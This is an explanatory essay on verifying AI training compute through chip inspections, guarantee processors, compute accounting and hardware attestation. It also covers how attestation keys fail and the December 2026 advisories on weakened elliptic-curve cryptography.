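*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early scheme for attesting training compute that borrows from nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency checks how countries use them. Harmful and useful AI models also need the same chips, so an inspector has to find out which kind a developer trained.

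The scheme works as follows.

1. While a chip helps to train a model, its memory holds part of the model's weights. At random moments the chip's firmware pauses the work, copies those weights into the developer's storage, and records their hash where the developer can't change it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals.
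3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of who owns each one. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the transcript of the run that produced it. Inspectors test whether the transcript is genuine.
5. If it is, they can see whether the run broke a rule, for example by using too many operations or forbidden data.

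The firmware has to copy the memory at random times, because a developer who knew the timing could load innocent weights beforehand. The hash ties the chip to a particular run, because one chip holds millions or billions of weights and a different run would almost certainly produce different ones.

Repeating the whole run to test a transcript would take as much compute as the original. Inspectors would instead choose a few pairs of saved weights, start from the earlier copy in each pair, and train on the same data for the same number of steps. Because tiny variations in the hardware make it impossible to repeat the training exactly, inspectors would accept a result that is close to the later copy.

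This method, called proof of learning, is the weakest part of the scheme. Researchers have produced fake transcripts that pass the original version of the test. Shavit's inspectors would face a harder problem, because the developer knows the true transcript and might spend more on forging another than it spent on the run. He suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which weights the firmware will record. But it isn't obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, because the model generates much of its training data during training. Shavit left finding a provably secure test as an open problem.

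He also wanted to protect developers' secrets. A developer would first hand over only hashes of its transcripts. It would later open the transcripts on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspectors would learn whether the transcripts passed without seeing the data or the weights.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share f of a developer's chips took part in a hidden run and inspectors check n chips at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of missing the run, so the chance of finding at least one chip that took part is:

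1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips took part, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them. At that share, the chance is about the same whether the developer owns 10,000 chips or 10 million.

But a training run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock of chips, so inspectors must check more chips to catch it. Shavit considers a run of about 10²⁵ operations, which 314 of NVIDIA's H100 chips could complete in a year at full speed. To have a 90% chance of catching it within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check 7 chips a year if the owner had 1,000, but 771 if the owner had 100,000. Several companies might also pool their chips, with each contributing only a few. To guard against this, an international body could sample the whole world's stock. Shavit estimates that for 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, this would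 take about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The simple formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random and that every chip used in the run has an honest record of it. Shavit's full version allows for chips that happen to have no record of the run. With one snapshot every ten days on average and monthly inspections, about 5% of the chips in the run would have no record, and 300 checks would succeed 94% of the time. With one snapshot a month, the success rate would fall to 85%.

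Falsified records weaken inspections more. If the developer altered the logs on every chip in the run and inspectors could spot only half of the alterations, 300 checks would succeed 78% of the time. If the developer kept those chips out of the directory, random checks would never find them.

Shavit doesn't expect remote attestation to prevent falsification by a government, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. He wants inspectors to examine the chips in person because most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

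### A guarantee processor beside the chip

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose doing more of the checking next to the chip, so that less information has to leave the developer's premises. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work. Their design, FlexHEG, would seal each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". Everything entering or leaving the chip would go through this processor, which could encrypt data and sign records of the chip's work.

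If somebody tried to open the enclosure, sensors would cause it to erase the key that signs the records. It could also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set them off remotely.

The signed records, which Petrie and colleagues call receipts, let a verifier learn a total without learning the details. In an invented example, chips A, B and C perform 3 × 10²², 2 × 10²² and 4 × 10²² operations on the same model. Each guarantee processor signs a receipt for its own chip's work and passes it on with the results. Another processor adds up the counts in the receipts and signs a statement that the model took fewer than 10²³ operations. The developer shows the regulator only that statement.

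A developer could try to get around the receipts by moving computation to places they don't cover. It could use other chips to generate unusually valuable training data, and the receipts would count the data but not the computation used to produce it. It could also train several smaller models, each below a legal limit, and combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues think the data problem is probably solvable. They suggest setting the limits cautiously to allow for combined models, which should be less capable than one model trained with the same total computation.

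Rival governments would have to believe that the guarantee processor contained no backdoor. The processor could be far smaller and simpler than an AI chip, so its makers could publish its design without revealing the secrets of the AI chip beside it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that each government could scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design. Another option is to put three processors from different manufacturers in each enclosure and accept any answer that at least two of them give.

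David "davidad" Dalrymple's original, more ambitious idea was that the chips would enforce agreed rules by themselves and never report to anyone, so no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that at least the first versions could not work this way. A chip used to search for flaws in a computer system can't detect whether its user means to repair or exploit them. New hardware would also need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a list of the chips' owners and locations.

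### Accounting for all of the work

A receipt can prove that a developer did a particular piece of work. To prove that it did no other large training run, the developer has to account for everything else its chips did. Petrie and colleagues credit this idea, called compute accounting, to a team that published *Verifying International Agreements on AI* a few months later (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

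Take a data centre with 10,000 chips. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and on average they run at 40% of that speed. There are about 2.6 million seconds in 30 days, so the chips perform:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations

If signed records cover 90% of this work, about 10²⁴ operations remain unexplained. That is enough to train GPT-3, the largest model OpenAI had released by 2020, three times. If the same gap appeared every month, the unexplained operations would add up to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in ten months. A verifier can't treat 90% coverage as nearly complete, because the absolute size of the remainder is what matters.

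The table compares four situations in this data centre over 30 days. All figures are in units of 10²⁴ operations.

| Situation | Work expected from the listed chips | Work in the records | Gap the verifier sees | Work that could be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records cover all 10,000 chips | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 of the chips have no records | 10.4 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The developer has 1,000 more chips that aren't on the list | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
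| The chips run at 44% of full speed but the records say 40% | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0 | 1.0 |

Compute accounting needs a full inventory because a developer can hide work on unlisted chips. If a tenth of its chips are unlisted, it can hide as much work as if it had withheld a tenth of its records. The records it does submit would still match the listed capacity, so the verifier would have no reason to be suspicious. Better signatures on the listed chips wouldn't reveal the work done on the others.

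Shavit proposes starting the inventory at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or below, which efficient training chips require. An international body could count the chips leaving these plants and record each change of owner, and location checks could help keep the list current. Somebody also has to decide which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves out gaming GPUs and ordinary processors. Including those would make the inventory vastly larger and extend it to personal computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable to police.

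Detecting the difference between 40% and 44% calls for a different remedy, a counter inside each chip that signs the number of operations the chip has performed. A developer could also exaggerate how much computation a legitimate job required and use the surplus for something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests catching this by rerunning parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could also build a cluster that mixes chips that keep records with chips that don't.

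### Whether existing TEEs could do the monitoring

Since AI companies are already putting models in TEEs to protect their customers' privacy, regulators might be able to use the same equipment. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines this idea. The essay came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, but it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.

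The paper identifies several advantages. An auditor would check an attestation in much the same way as a customer's app does now. The protected software could also log how much computing each job used without showing anyone the customers' messages. Because companies can sell privacy, they have a commercial reason to solve many of the technical problems themselves, which they wouldn't have with a system built only for inspectors.

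The main gap is that an attestation from a confidential virtual machine covers only that machine. The operator could start a second one on the same hardware, with a different model and no log, and neither would detect the other. Gloria Z calculates that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that secretly used 1% of its capacity this way would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed. This assumes that the GPUs run at full speed. At 40% of full speed it would take more than nine months, but a country planning to break a treaty might be willing to wait.

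The essay suggests several ways to close this gap, including measuring power use and testing what is in a GPU's memory. In the memory test, the auditor asks for a quick calculation that needs a particular set of weights. If those weights have been removed to make room for something else, the GPU can't return the result in time.

A treaty would also have to deal with who makes the hardware. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem, because outsiders can't inspect how the chips are designed and manufactured. Anyone with access to the manufacturers' signing keys could produce valid attestations for software that never ran, even without a chip. A government is unlikely to accept that risk if every manufacturer is based in its rival's country. Shavit notes that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Microsoft have agreed to use Caliptra, an open design for a security component. But publishing a design doesn't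 prove that the factory followed it, so governments would also have to examine finished chips.

### Simpler mechanisms

Some proposals would give a verifier less information than FlexHEG but would be easier to build. The table gives Ansari's ratings of four of them.

| Mechanism | What the verifier learns | How a developer might defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and network records | Hours of chip use and how many chips were connected | Use its own data centre, or several cloud companies | Deployable now |
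| Workload classification | Whether a chip's activity looks like training | Add pointless work, or split the run up | Deployable now if operators cooperate; needs more engineering to resist evasion |
| Power monitoring of a whole site | That the site is doing a lot of computing | Attribute the power to something else, such as climate simulation | Deployable now for rough detection; needs more engineering to identify AI |
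| Signed meters on the chip | How many operations or clock cycles the chip performed | Tamper with the meter | Needs research and development |

Ansari cites tests in which software correctly identified AI training 95% of the time across ten types of model. But nobody in those tests was trying to disguise the training, as a developer breaking a rule would. He also found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

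O'Gara and colleagues recommend putting the meter in a TEE or another secure part of the chip. It could count clock cycles, which are easy to track and roughly indicate how much computing the chip has done. H100s already count operations and memory use, but NVIDIA designed those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against cheating. A regulator also can't tell from a meter whether the operations were used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

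Another approach is to make large training runs impractical on some chips, so that those chips don't need close monitoring. The manufacturer could join chips into small groups, or pods, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them. In a large run, the chips must constantly exchange updates to the weights, which the slow connections would prevent. O'Gara and colleagues point out two weaknesses. Researchers are getting better at training over slow connections, and an attacker might need to compromise only a few devices to carry the combined updates between pods, whereas defeating most other mechanisms would require tampering with every chip.

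Chips could also require a licence for each block of work. The chip would count its operations and, when it had used up the licence, stop or slow down until it received a new one. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of some processors. Licensing each block of work would limit computation as well as measure it, and would give the issuer the power, described in the previous section, to shut down chips.

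### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne expect that chip makers would need one to four years to build FlexHEG into all their leading designs. Once a new generation is on sale, developers take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop using the old one for their most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites a slower estimate of 5.5 to 8 years, with 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the mechanism to spread.

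Petrie and Aarne also set a goal of having FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, ahead of a wave of data centre construction. By their own figures, hardware built into the chips could not meet that goal. If a manufacturer started work in December 2026, its new chips would displace the old ones between mid-2030 and late 2034.

Petrie and Aarne offer some faster routes. One is to replace the network card, which connects each server to the rest of the cluster and handles much of the data passing between them. Amazon already swaps in its own network cards on some NVIDIA systems, so the replacement is physically possible, although large cloud companies would have to change their existing network software. The quickest is to record training inside TEEs, a method that EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing in 2025. Such a record can show how a developer trained a particular model, but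 it can't stop the developer from training another one outside the TEE. Petrie and Aarne think this might be good enough for a government regulating its own companies, which would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat the system. They don't think it would hold against a sophisticated state with unrestricted access to the machines.

FlexHEG's enclosures might not keep attackers out either. Petrie and Aarne write that states can probably break into the best enclosures available today, though nobody knows what it would cost per chip. The enclosure also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a chip such as NVIDIA's B200, which is hard to do without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. For a treaty, it might be enough that any break-in leaves visible damage. A country that wanted to cheat would then have to break into thousands of enclosures without an inspector noticing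 damage to any of them.

The chips already in use are a harder problem. In 2023 Shavit counted hundreds of thousands that governments might be unable to modify or even find, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the number grows as long as manufacturers sell chips without the new features. Old chips gradually become too slow to train the most advanced models, but they can still reach a fixed compute threshold. For example, 10,000 chips like those in the example above could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month. Petrie and colleagues suggest fitting seals and cameras to existing data centres, which is much quicker than replacing the chips but works only in data centres that inspectors know about.

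### Trade secrets and control of the rules

Developers have good reason to worry about what verification might reveal. For a simple rule, such as a limit on operations, the receipts could reveal very little. A rule about training methods or data is harder, because someone has to decide whether the details comply. Where a processor can't check this, Petrie and colleagues suggest that an auditor could read the detailed records in a supervised room and leave with only a conclusion. But an auditor who knows AI well enough to judge compliance would probably remember something useful to a competitor.

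The ability to change the rules gives power as well as flexibility. FlexHEG's firmware would accept new rules only if certain parties had signed them. Depending on how governments set it up, those parties might be the chip's owner alone or a group of states. To make owners install updates, the guarantee processor could block any chip that went too long, for example three months, without one.

Requiring several states to sign each firmware update would stop any one of them from imposing a rule on the others. But if every state must sign and old firmware expires, any one state could stop everybody's chips by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips keep some basic permissions after their firmware expires, such as working in small clusters or running models already approved as safe. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in those permissions, since owners could decline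 the correction.

They acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". They propose a milder alternative, a chip that signs records but never blocks a computation. Owners could also bind themselves to a rule for a fixed period in exchange for the same commitment from a rival. They argue that a chip that only keeps records would give states no coercive power they don't already have. But a government could order the owner to hand over those records, which would be more detailed and reliable than anything it can demand now.

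### Tests since mid-2025

Petrie and Aarne mentioned one early FlexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power use very precisely. Power is useful to measure because a developer can't easily falsify it without altering the equipment, and because the sensor doesn't depend on the chip's own software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the same approach to NVIDIA's H200. Its measurements cover training, inference and work unrelated to AI, including cases where the GPU was secretly used for training when it was supposedly answering queries. The earlier classification tests left out this kind of deception. A data centre would be a much harder setting because it has thousands of GPUs and its operator could spend months learning to imitate the expected pattern.

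Amodo Design, which supplied the sensors, rents out GPUs fitted with them for security research. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on such technology as a small group.

Confidential computing has advanced faster because customers pay for it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's version now encrypts the direct links between GPUs. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system extends this protection to a rack of 72 GPUs. The largest training runs use more than a thousand times as many, so a record of a whole run would still have to combine evidence from many racks.

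Nobody has demonstrated a complete system that accounts for all the work in a large data centre. The tools aren't ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 1 December 2026), an overview whose author doesn't claim to be an expert. If countries agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. Workload verification would let them turn the data centres back on for permitted work.

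## How attestations fail

A verifier can follow the procedure correctly and still accept a false attestation. It checks that a recognised key signed the measurements and the nonce, so anyone who can produce that signature can choose the measurements. An attacker might extract the key from a chip, tamper with a machine in their possession, or calculate the key from public information. A manufacturer can revoke one stolen key, but a weakness in the mathematics behind the signatures makes every key of that type suspect. In December 2026 the US government warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

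### When a key leaves the hardware

Someone who copies an attestation key out of a chip no longer needs the chip and can use the key on a thousand computers at once. With a copied key, the intruder in the hospital example could report the approved driver while running the altered one.

The verifier has few ways to detect a stolen key, because the signatures it produces are mathematically valid. The verifier might see the key used more often than a single machine could use it, or in two distant places at the same moment. A thief who uses the key sparingly avoids both signs, and the manufacturer may learn of the theft only when somebody publishes or sells the key.

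Keys can also leak through a side channel, a by-product of a chip's work, such as timing or power use, that reveals a secret. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) describes a side-channel flaw in Infineon components that became public in 2024. It affected YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to websites. Yubico can't update a YubiKey's firmware after programming it, so owners who wanted the flaw fixed in hardware had to replace the device.

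### Cancelling keys that honest devices share

To revoke a stolen key, the manufacturer tells verifiers to reject it. If every device has its own key, this shuts out the device the key came from and any copies the thief made of the key. But if the manufacturer protects privacy by giving a whole batch of devices the same key, revoking it leaves every device in the batch unable to pass attestation.

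Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10 million phones and thieves extract the keys from five of them, each from a different batch if there is more than one batch.

| Phones sharing each key | Honest phones that can no longer attest | Share of all phones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 499,995 | 5% |
| 10 million | 9,999,995 | Nearly 100% |

The honest owners can't fix this themselves. The manufacturer has to confirm that each phone is genuine before issuing it a new key, and the phone would normally prove that with the key the manufacturer has just revoked. So the phone needs a second secret from the factory, or its owner has to take it somewhere for inspection. Direct Anonymous Attestation avoids the problem, but only once verifiers know the stolen secret.

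A design flaw is harder to deal with than a theft. It may let attackers extract the key from any chip of that generation, and the manufacturer doesn't know which owners have done so. If the fault is in the firmware, an update can fix it, but requiring the new version isn't enough, because an attacker who took the key earlier can sign a statement that the chip is running the new firmware.

The chip therefore needs a new key that the old firmware could never have read. One way to arrange this is for the hardware to keep a deeper secret from all firmware, and to compute each attestation key from that secret and the firmware's version number:

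key for version v = H(secret ‖ v)

Someone who extracts the version 6 key can't work back to the chip's deeper secret, so they can't compute the version 7 key. The manufacturer certifies the version 7 keys and tells verifiers to stop accepting version 6. Honest owners only have to install the update. But if the flaw exposes the deeper secret, no update can make the chip's signatures reliable again, and the manufacturer has to either revoke the whole generation of chips or leave verifiers vulnerable.

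### Why a relying party may go on accepting them

Revoking a generation mostly hurts people who have done nothing wrong, and a business may decide that it would rather tolerate some forgery. Suppose a bank loses $50 when it refuses an honest customer and $5,000 when it accepts a forged attestation (both figures are invented). If a share q of the attestations from the flawed chips are forgeries, accepting them all costs less than refusing them all as long as:

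5,000q < 50(1 − q)

This holds until q reaches about 1%. But the bank can't easily measure q, and q may rise once criminals learn that the bank still accepts the old chips. The calculation also leaves out other people's losses. A company may save money by sending its customers' medical records to a flawed server, but the customers bear the risk.

A government checking compliance with a treaty can be much less tolerant, since a single forged set of records might conceal a training run. But if every chip in a data centre belongs to the flawed generation, rejecting their records leaves all of the centre's work unexplained. The government would then have to send inspectors or demand that the centre shut down until it has new chips.

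Some relying parties accept revoked keys unintentionally. An Android developer who uses hardware attestation directly has to check for revoked keys on the app's own server, and one who forgets will keep accepting them. A verifier that uses stored copies of NVIDIA's certificate information won't detect a revocation until somebody refreshes the copies. The manufacturer may also hesitate to revoke a generation of chips, because doing so makes its own customers' machines less useful. If one company sells the chips, certifies their keys and runs the verification service, nobody else can easily overrule it.

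### Attackers who own the machine

Fedorkow and colleagues' advice to protect equipment physically makes sense for a company that wants to keep thieves away from its routers, but it doesn't help a verifier who expects the owner to cheat. In a game, the potential cheat is the player holding the phone, and under a treaty it is a state with its own laboratories. Customers of attested inference have the same problem, because they want to keep their data from the staff of a company that often controls the building where the servers are housed.

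Isolating a program from other software doesn't necessarily protect it from someone who can open the machine. A security product's threat model lists the attacks it is meant to resist. If that list leaves out physical attacks, a successful one may not breach anything the manufacturer promised. The customer's software will still report a valid attestation, because the signature carries no information about who has had physical access to the server. A customer therefore has to read the threat model and find out who can enter the building where the server is kept.

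The damage depends on what the attacker obtains. Reading data passing through one opened server exposes the customers whose queries go to that server. Extracting the server's attestation key is worse, because the operator could use it to make any number of unprotected servers pass as protected.

Shavit and the FlexHEG team rely on inspectors to find the damage, but a customer paying for a private chatbot can't send inspectors. The customer might rely on an auditor who visits the data centre, or choose a provider that rents its servers from a different company, so that two companies would have to cooperate to cheat. Either way, the customer relies on people and contracts for protection that the attestation appeared to supply by itself.

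### The warnings of December 2026

An attacker who can calculate a private key doesn't need to steal it or open a chip. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately (NSA 2026). Post-quantum methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break older methods. This time the agency was also acting because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some systems already in use.

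The NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies were calmer in a joint statement that day, saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

On 3 December NIST (2026), the US standards institute, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to accelerate their plans "aggressively". The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) had already told the government's own agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. Johnson's *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (2026) reports that NIST now plans to retire the older methods faster than it had intended.

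Two days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. Both companies said that the post-quantum standards don't share them and that the public faces no immediate threat. They are still moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They are keeping their methods secret.

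None of these statements specifies an algorithm or the resources an attack would require. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) warns against confusing the secret findings with papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. Those papers concern lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. Outside cryptographers judged the papers interesting but no threat to anything in use. The companies say the two sets of results are unrelated.

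#### What outsiders infer

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic code for the Go programming language, made the most detailed attempt to identify the algorithm. His *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) compares the methods that the NSA's technical advisory flags with those it still allows.

| Signature method | The NSA's advice | Valsorda's reading |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 and Ed25519, which use 256-bit elliptic curves | Find out where systems use them | Probably broken, or much weaker than believed |
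| P-384, which uses a larger curve | An acceptable minimum for root keys | May do for now |
| RSA with 3,072-bit keys | An acceptable minimum for root keys | May do for now |
| RSA with 2,048-bit keys | Allowed where older equipment needs it | A last resort |
| ML-DSA, a post-quantum method | Move to it | Sound |

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already called for P-384 or for RSA with at least 3,072 bits. The new list could look like this even without a new attack. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, quotes the cryptographer Adam Back, who also notes that the NSA's approved list has excluded P-256 since 2015.

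This explains why P-256 is missing from the list, but not why 2,048-bit RSA gets an exception. The earlier guidance ruled out both, and of the two, the new advice allows only 2,048-bit RSA. The exception could reflect what old government equipment uses, so it is a hint rather than proof.

Browser makers have also singled out P-256. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning on websites whose certificates depend on a certificate authority's P-256 key. Google gave no reason beyond the NSA's call for urgency. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a similar move by Mozilla. Mozilla's cryptographers say nobody has told them what the discovery is, but they understand it to be a substantial advance that works on ordinary computers. They describe a possible "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets.

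Bruce Schneier, a security writer, says a reliable source told him that P-256 was broken. He says he doesn't know the details, and notes that cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than it was designed to be, even if nobody can exploit the weakness in practice. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advises people to assume that RSA is affected too. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories, which he believes set a strategic priority rather than announce an emergency.

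*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. It appeared on 3 December, before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found real mathematical weaknesses. Based on the public evidence, P-256 is the most likely weakened algorithm, but its remaining strength is unknown.

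Outsiders may find it harder to learn about cryptographic weaknesses. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* relays a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA is considering new rules for AI-powered cryptography research. The rules could require security clearances for sensitive work and limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening their models' safeguards against helping with cryptographic attacks. These steps might slow criminals, but most verifiers would then depend on a few informed parties to tell them which signatures are safe.

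### What a weaker curve would do to attestation

Nobody should be able to work out an elliptic-curve private key from the public one, just as nobody should be able to work out the secret x from the public y in Schnorr's protocol. For a 256-bit curve, the best published method takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. Petersson cites a speculative estimate from an outside analysis that a new method might need between 2⁶⁴ and 2⁸⁵.

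The attack would be a serious threat at the low end of that range but impractical at the high end. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 chips that each perform a billion of these operations per second. Finding one private key would take about two days at 2⁶⁴ operations and about 12,000 years at 2⁸⁵. Petersson cautions that the real difficulty would also depend on factors such as memory and whether an attacker could reuse work from one key on the next.

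If each key took two days to break, an attacker would probably skip individual phones and target a key near the top of a manufacturer's certificate chain. The public half of that key is available because every verifier needs it to check certificates. With the private half, the attacker could certify any number of chips that don't exist, each with its own key and serial number. No key would appear in two places at once, and an ordinary revocation list wouldn't include the new certificates.

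A manufacturer that kept good factory records could publish a list of every genuine chip's public key and tell verifiers to reject all others. To impersonate a chip, an attacker would then have to calculate that chip's private key. Impersonating a thousand chips would take a thousand calculations instead of one, unless the attacker could share work between them. This is a useful stopgap, but on phones a public list of device keys would be bad for privacy.

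Schnabl and colleagues and the FlexHEG designers suggest using hardware from several manufacturers. This doesn't help much against a mathematical advance if all the manufacturers sign with the same weak elliptic curve, because that one advance would defeat them all.

Old records are also at risk, because a nonce protects only a live exchange. Signed training records or audit results may need to stay credible for years, and someone who later obtains the key could sign a different version and backdate it. Entering the records in a public log when they are made would limit such backdating, because the log's tree depends on a hash function rather than on elliptic curves.

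Confidential queries, by contrast, may already be at risk. The NSA warns that adversaries are storing encrypted traffic to read later, and that traffic could include a customer's query to an attested server. Valsorda therefore gives priority to replacing key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on an encryption key. Internet software can often adopt post-quantum key exchange through an ordinary update, but attestation signatures are harder to replace because the hardware makes them.

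### What an update can replace

Some parts of an attestation are much easier to change than others. The NSA singles out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which it says may be "difficult or impossible to update" after purchase.

| Part | Can anyone change it on a machine already sold? |
|---|---|
| The relying party's rules and the verifier's allowlist | Yes, without touching the device |
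| The verifier's list of trusted root keys | Yes, but removing an old root shuts out devices that depend on it |
| The device's operating system and drivers | Yes, usually with an ordinary update |
| The attestation key and its certificate | Only if the chip can use the new algorithm and can still prove that it is genuine |
| The firmware that creates signatures | Only if the maker allows updates and the chip has enough memory and processing power |
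| Start-up code in read-only memory, and keys built into the chip | No, so the owner has to replace the chip or the whole board |

According to Petersson, P-256 is common in TPMs and in the secure elements of phones. That doesn't establish which signature method a particular product uses for each certificate in its chain, or whether the maker can change that method. An attacker needs to break only one key in the chain, so a chip that signs its quotes with P-384 gains little security if a P-256 key signed its certificate.

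YubiKeys show how hardware and outside services can each delay a change. Petersson notes that their login function supports P-384 only from firmware version 5.6. Owners of older keys can't install that version, and owners of newer keys can use P-384 only on websites whose operators have chosen to support it.

If a chip can make a post-quantum key, the manufacturer has to certify that key, and the chip would normally prove its identity with its old one. Attackers who can calculate old keys can therefore request new certificates in the names of genuine chips. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to certify the new keys while the old signatures are still trustworthy, or rely on a different kind of secret recorded at the factory. IBM never recorded its early TPMs' endorsement keys, so it had no comparable factory record to use.

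Firmware updates have a similar weakness. A device installs new firmware after checking the manufacturer's signature, so if that signature uses a weak method, an attacker could sign a malicious update. An update that adds a stronger method still has to pass the old check. If the code for that check is in read-only memory, the device may keep accepting signatures made with the weak method even after the update.

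Verifiers then have to stop trusting the old roots. Hurst points out that adding a new root doesn't protect a client that still trusts an old one, because an attacker can keep forging certificates under the old root. Valsorda likewise says authentication is secure only once no vulnerable root remains. Chrome can set a date in March because website operators can get replacement certificates. If an attested chip can't get a replacement, the verifier has to refuse the chip or accept the risk of forgeries.

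Soghoian fears that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and may take important systems offline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has kept to its timetable, under which the most important work should finish by the start of 2031. Even a long deadline may not be enough without replacement hardware. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system for signing internet domain records. US agencies were supposed to adopt it by December 2009, but some federal domains are still unsigned nearly seventeen years later.

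Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite much of their own software by mid-2027. If any chips they use have vulnerable keys fixed in the hardware, they will have to wait for new chips from the manufacturers. Hurst advises buyers to ask, before signing a contract, how a device can change the algorithm it uses to verify firmware. If the only way is to replace the board, buyers can still choose another product.

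## Which of the web's arguments carry over to AI

The disputes over browsers and phones were mostly about companies that wanted to know what was running on a person's own device and could refuse that person service. With AI chips, the owner is usually a company, and the party asking for evidence may be that company's customer.

| Use | Who owns the device | Who wants the evidence | What the owner could gain by lying |
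|---|---|---|---|
| Websites and apps | The user | The site or the app's operator | Freedom to run other software, or a chance to cheat |
| Attested inference | An AI or cloud company | Its customer | Access to private queries, or savings from running a cheaper model |
| Chip location | A data centre operator | An export regulator | Profit from a smuggled chip |
| Training compute | An AI developer, perhaps with a state behind it | A regulator or a rival state | A hidden training run |

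AI chips also have far fewer owners than phones do. Billions of people own phones, and almost none can negotiate with Google. Data centre operators buy chips by the thousand and employ lawyers and security staff, and inspectors can visit their buildings. Attestation therefore threatens ordinary people's freedom less as long as it stays in data centres.

### Owner override on an AI chip

Schoen accepted that if owners could falsify their computers' reports, nobody could rely on a computer whose owner they distrusted. One of his examples was SETI@Home, whose volunteers ran a shared calculation on their own computers and might send back false results.

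Schoen's override would create the same problem for attested inference and training records. If a cloud company could make its servers report the approved software whatever they were actually running, a hospital would learn nothing from the report. A developer that could override its training records could hide whatever it wanted. Location checks based on response time are a partial exception. The override changes what a chip reports about its software, but it wouldn't make a chip in Shenzhen respond any faster to a reference server in Singapore.

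Schoen argued that the override took nothing away from existing PCs. That defence doesn't work for AI chips, because companies already sell attested inference and some customers chose it because the provider can't easily falsify its reports. The provider, as the chips' owner, also benefits because this makes its product better.

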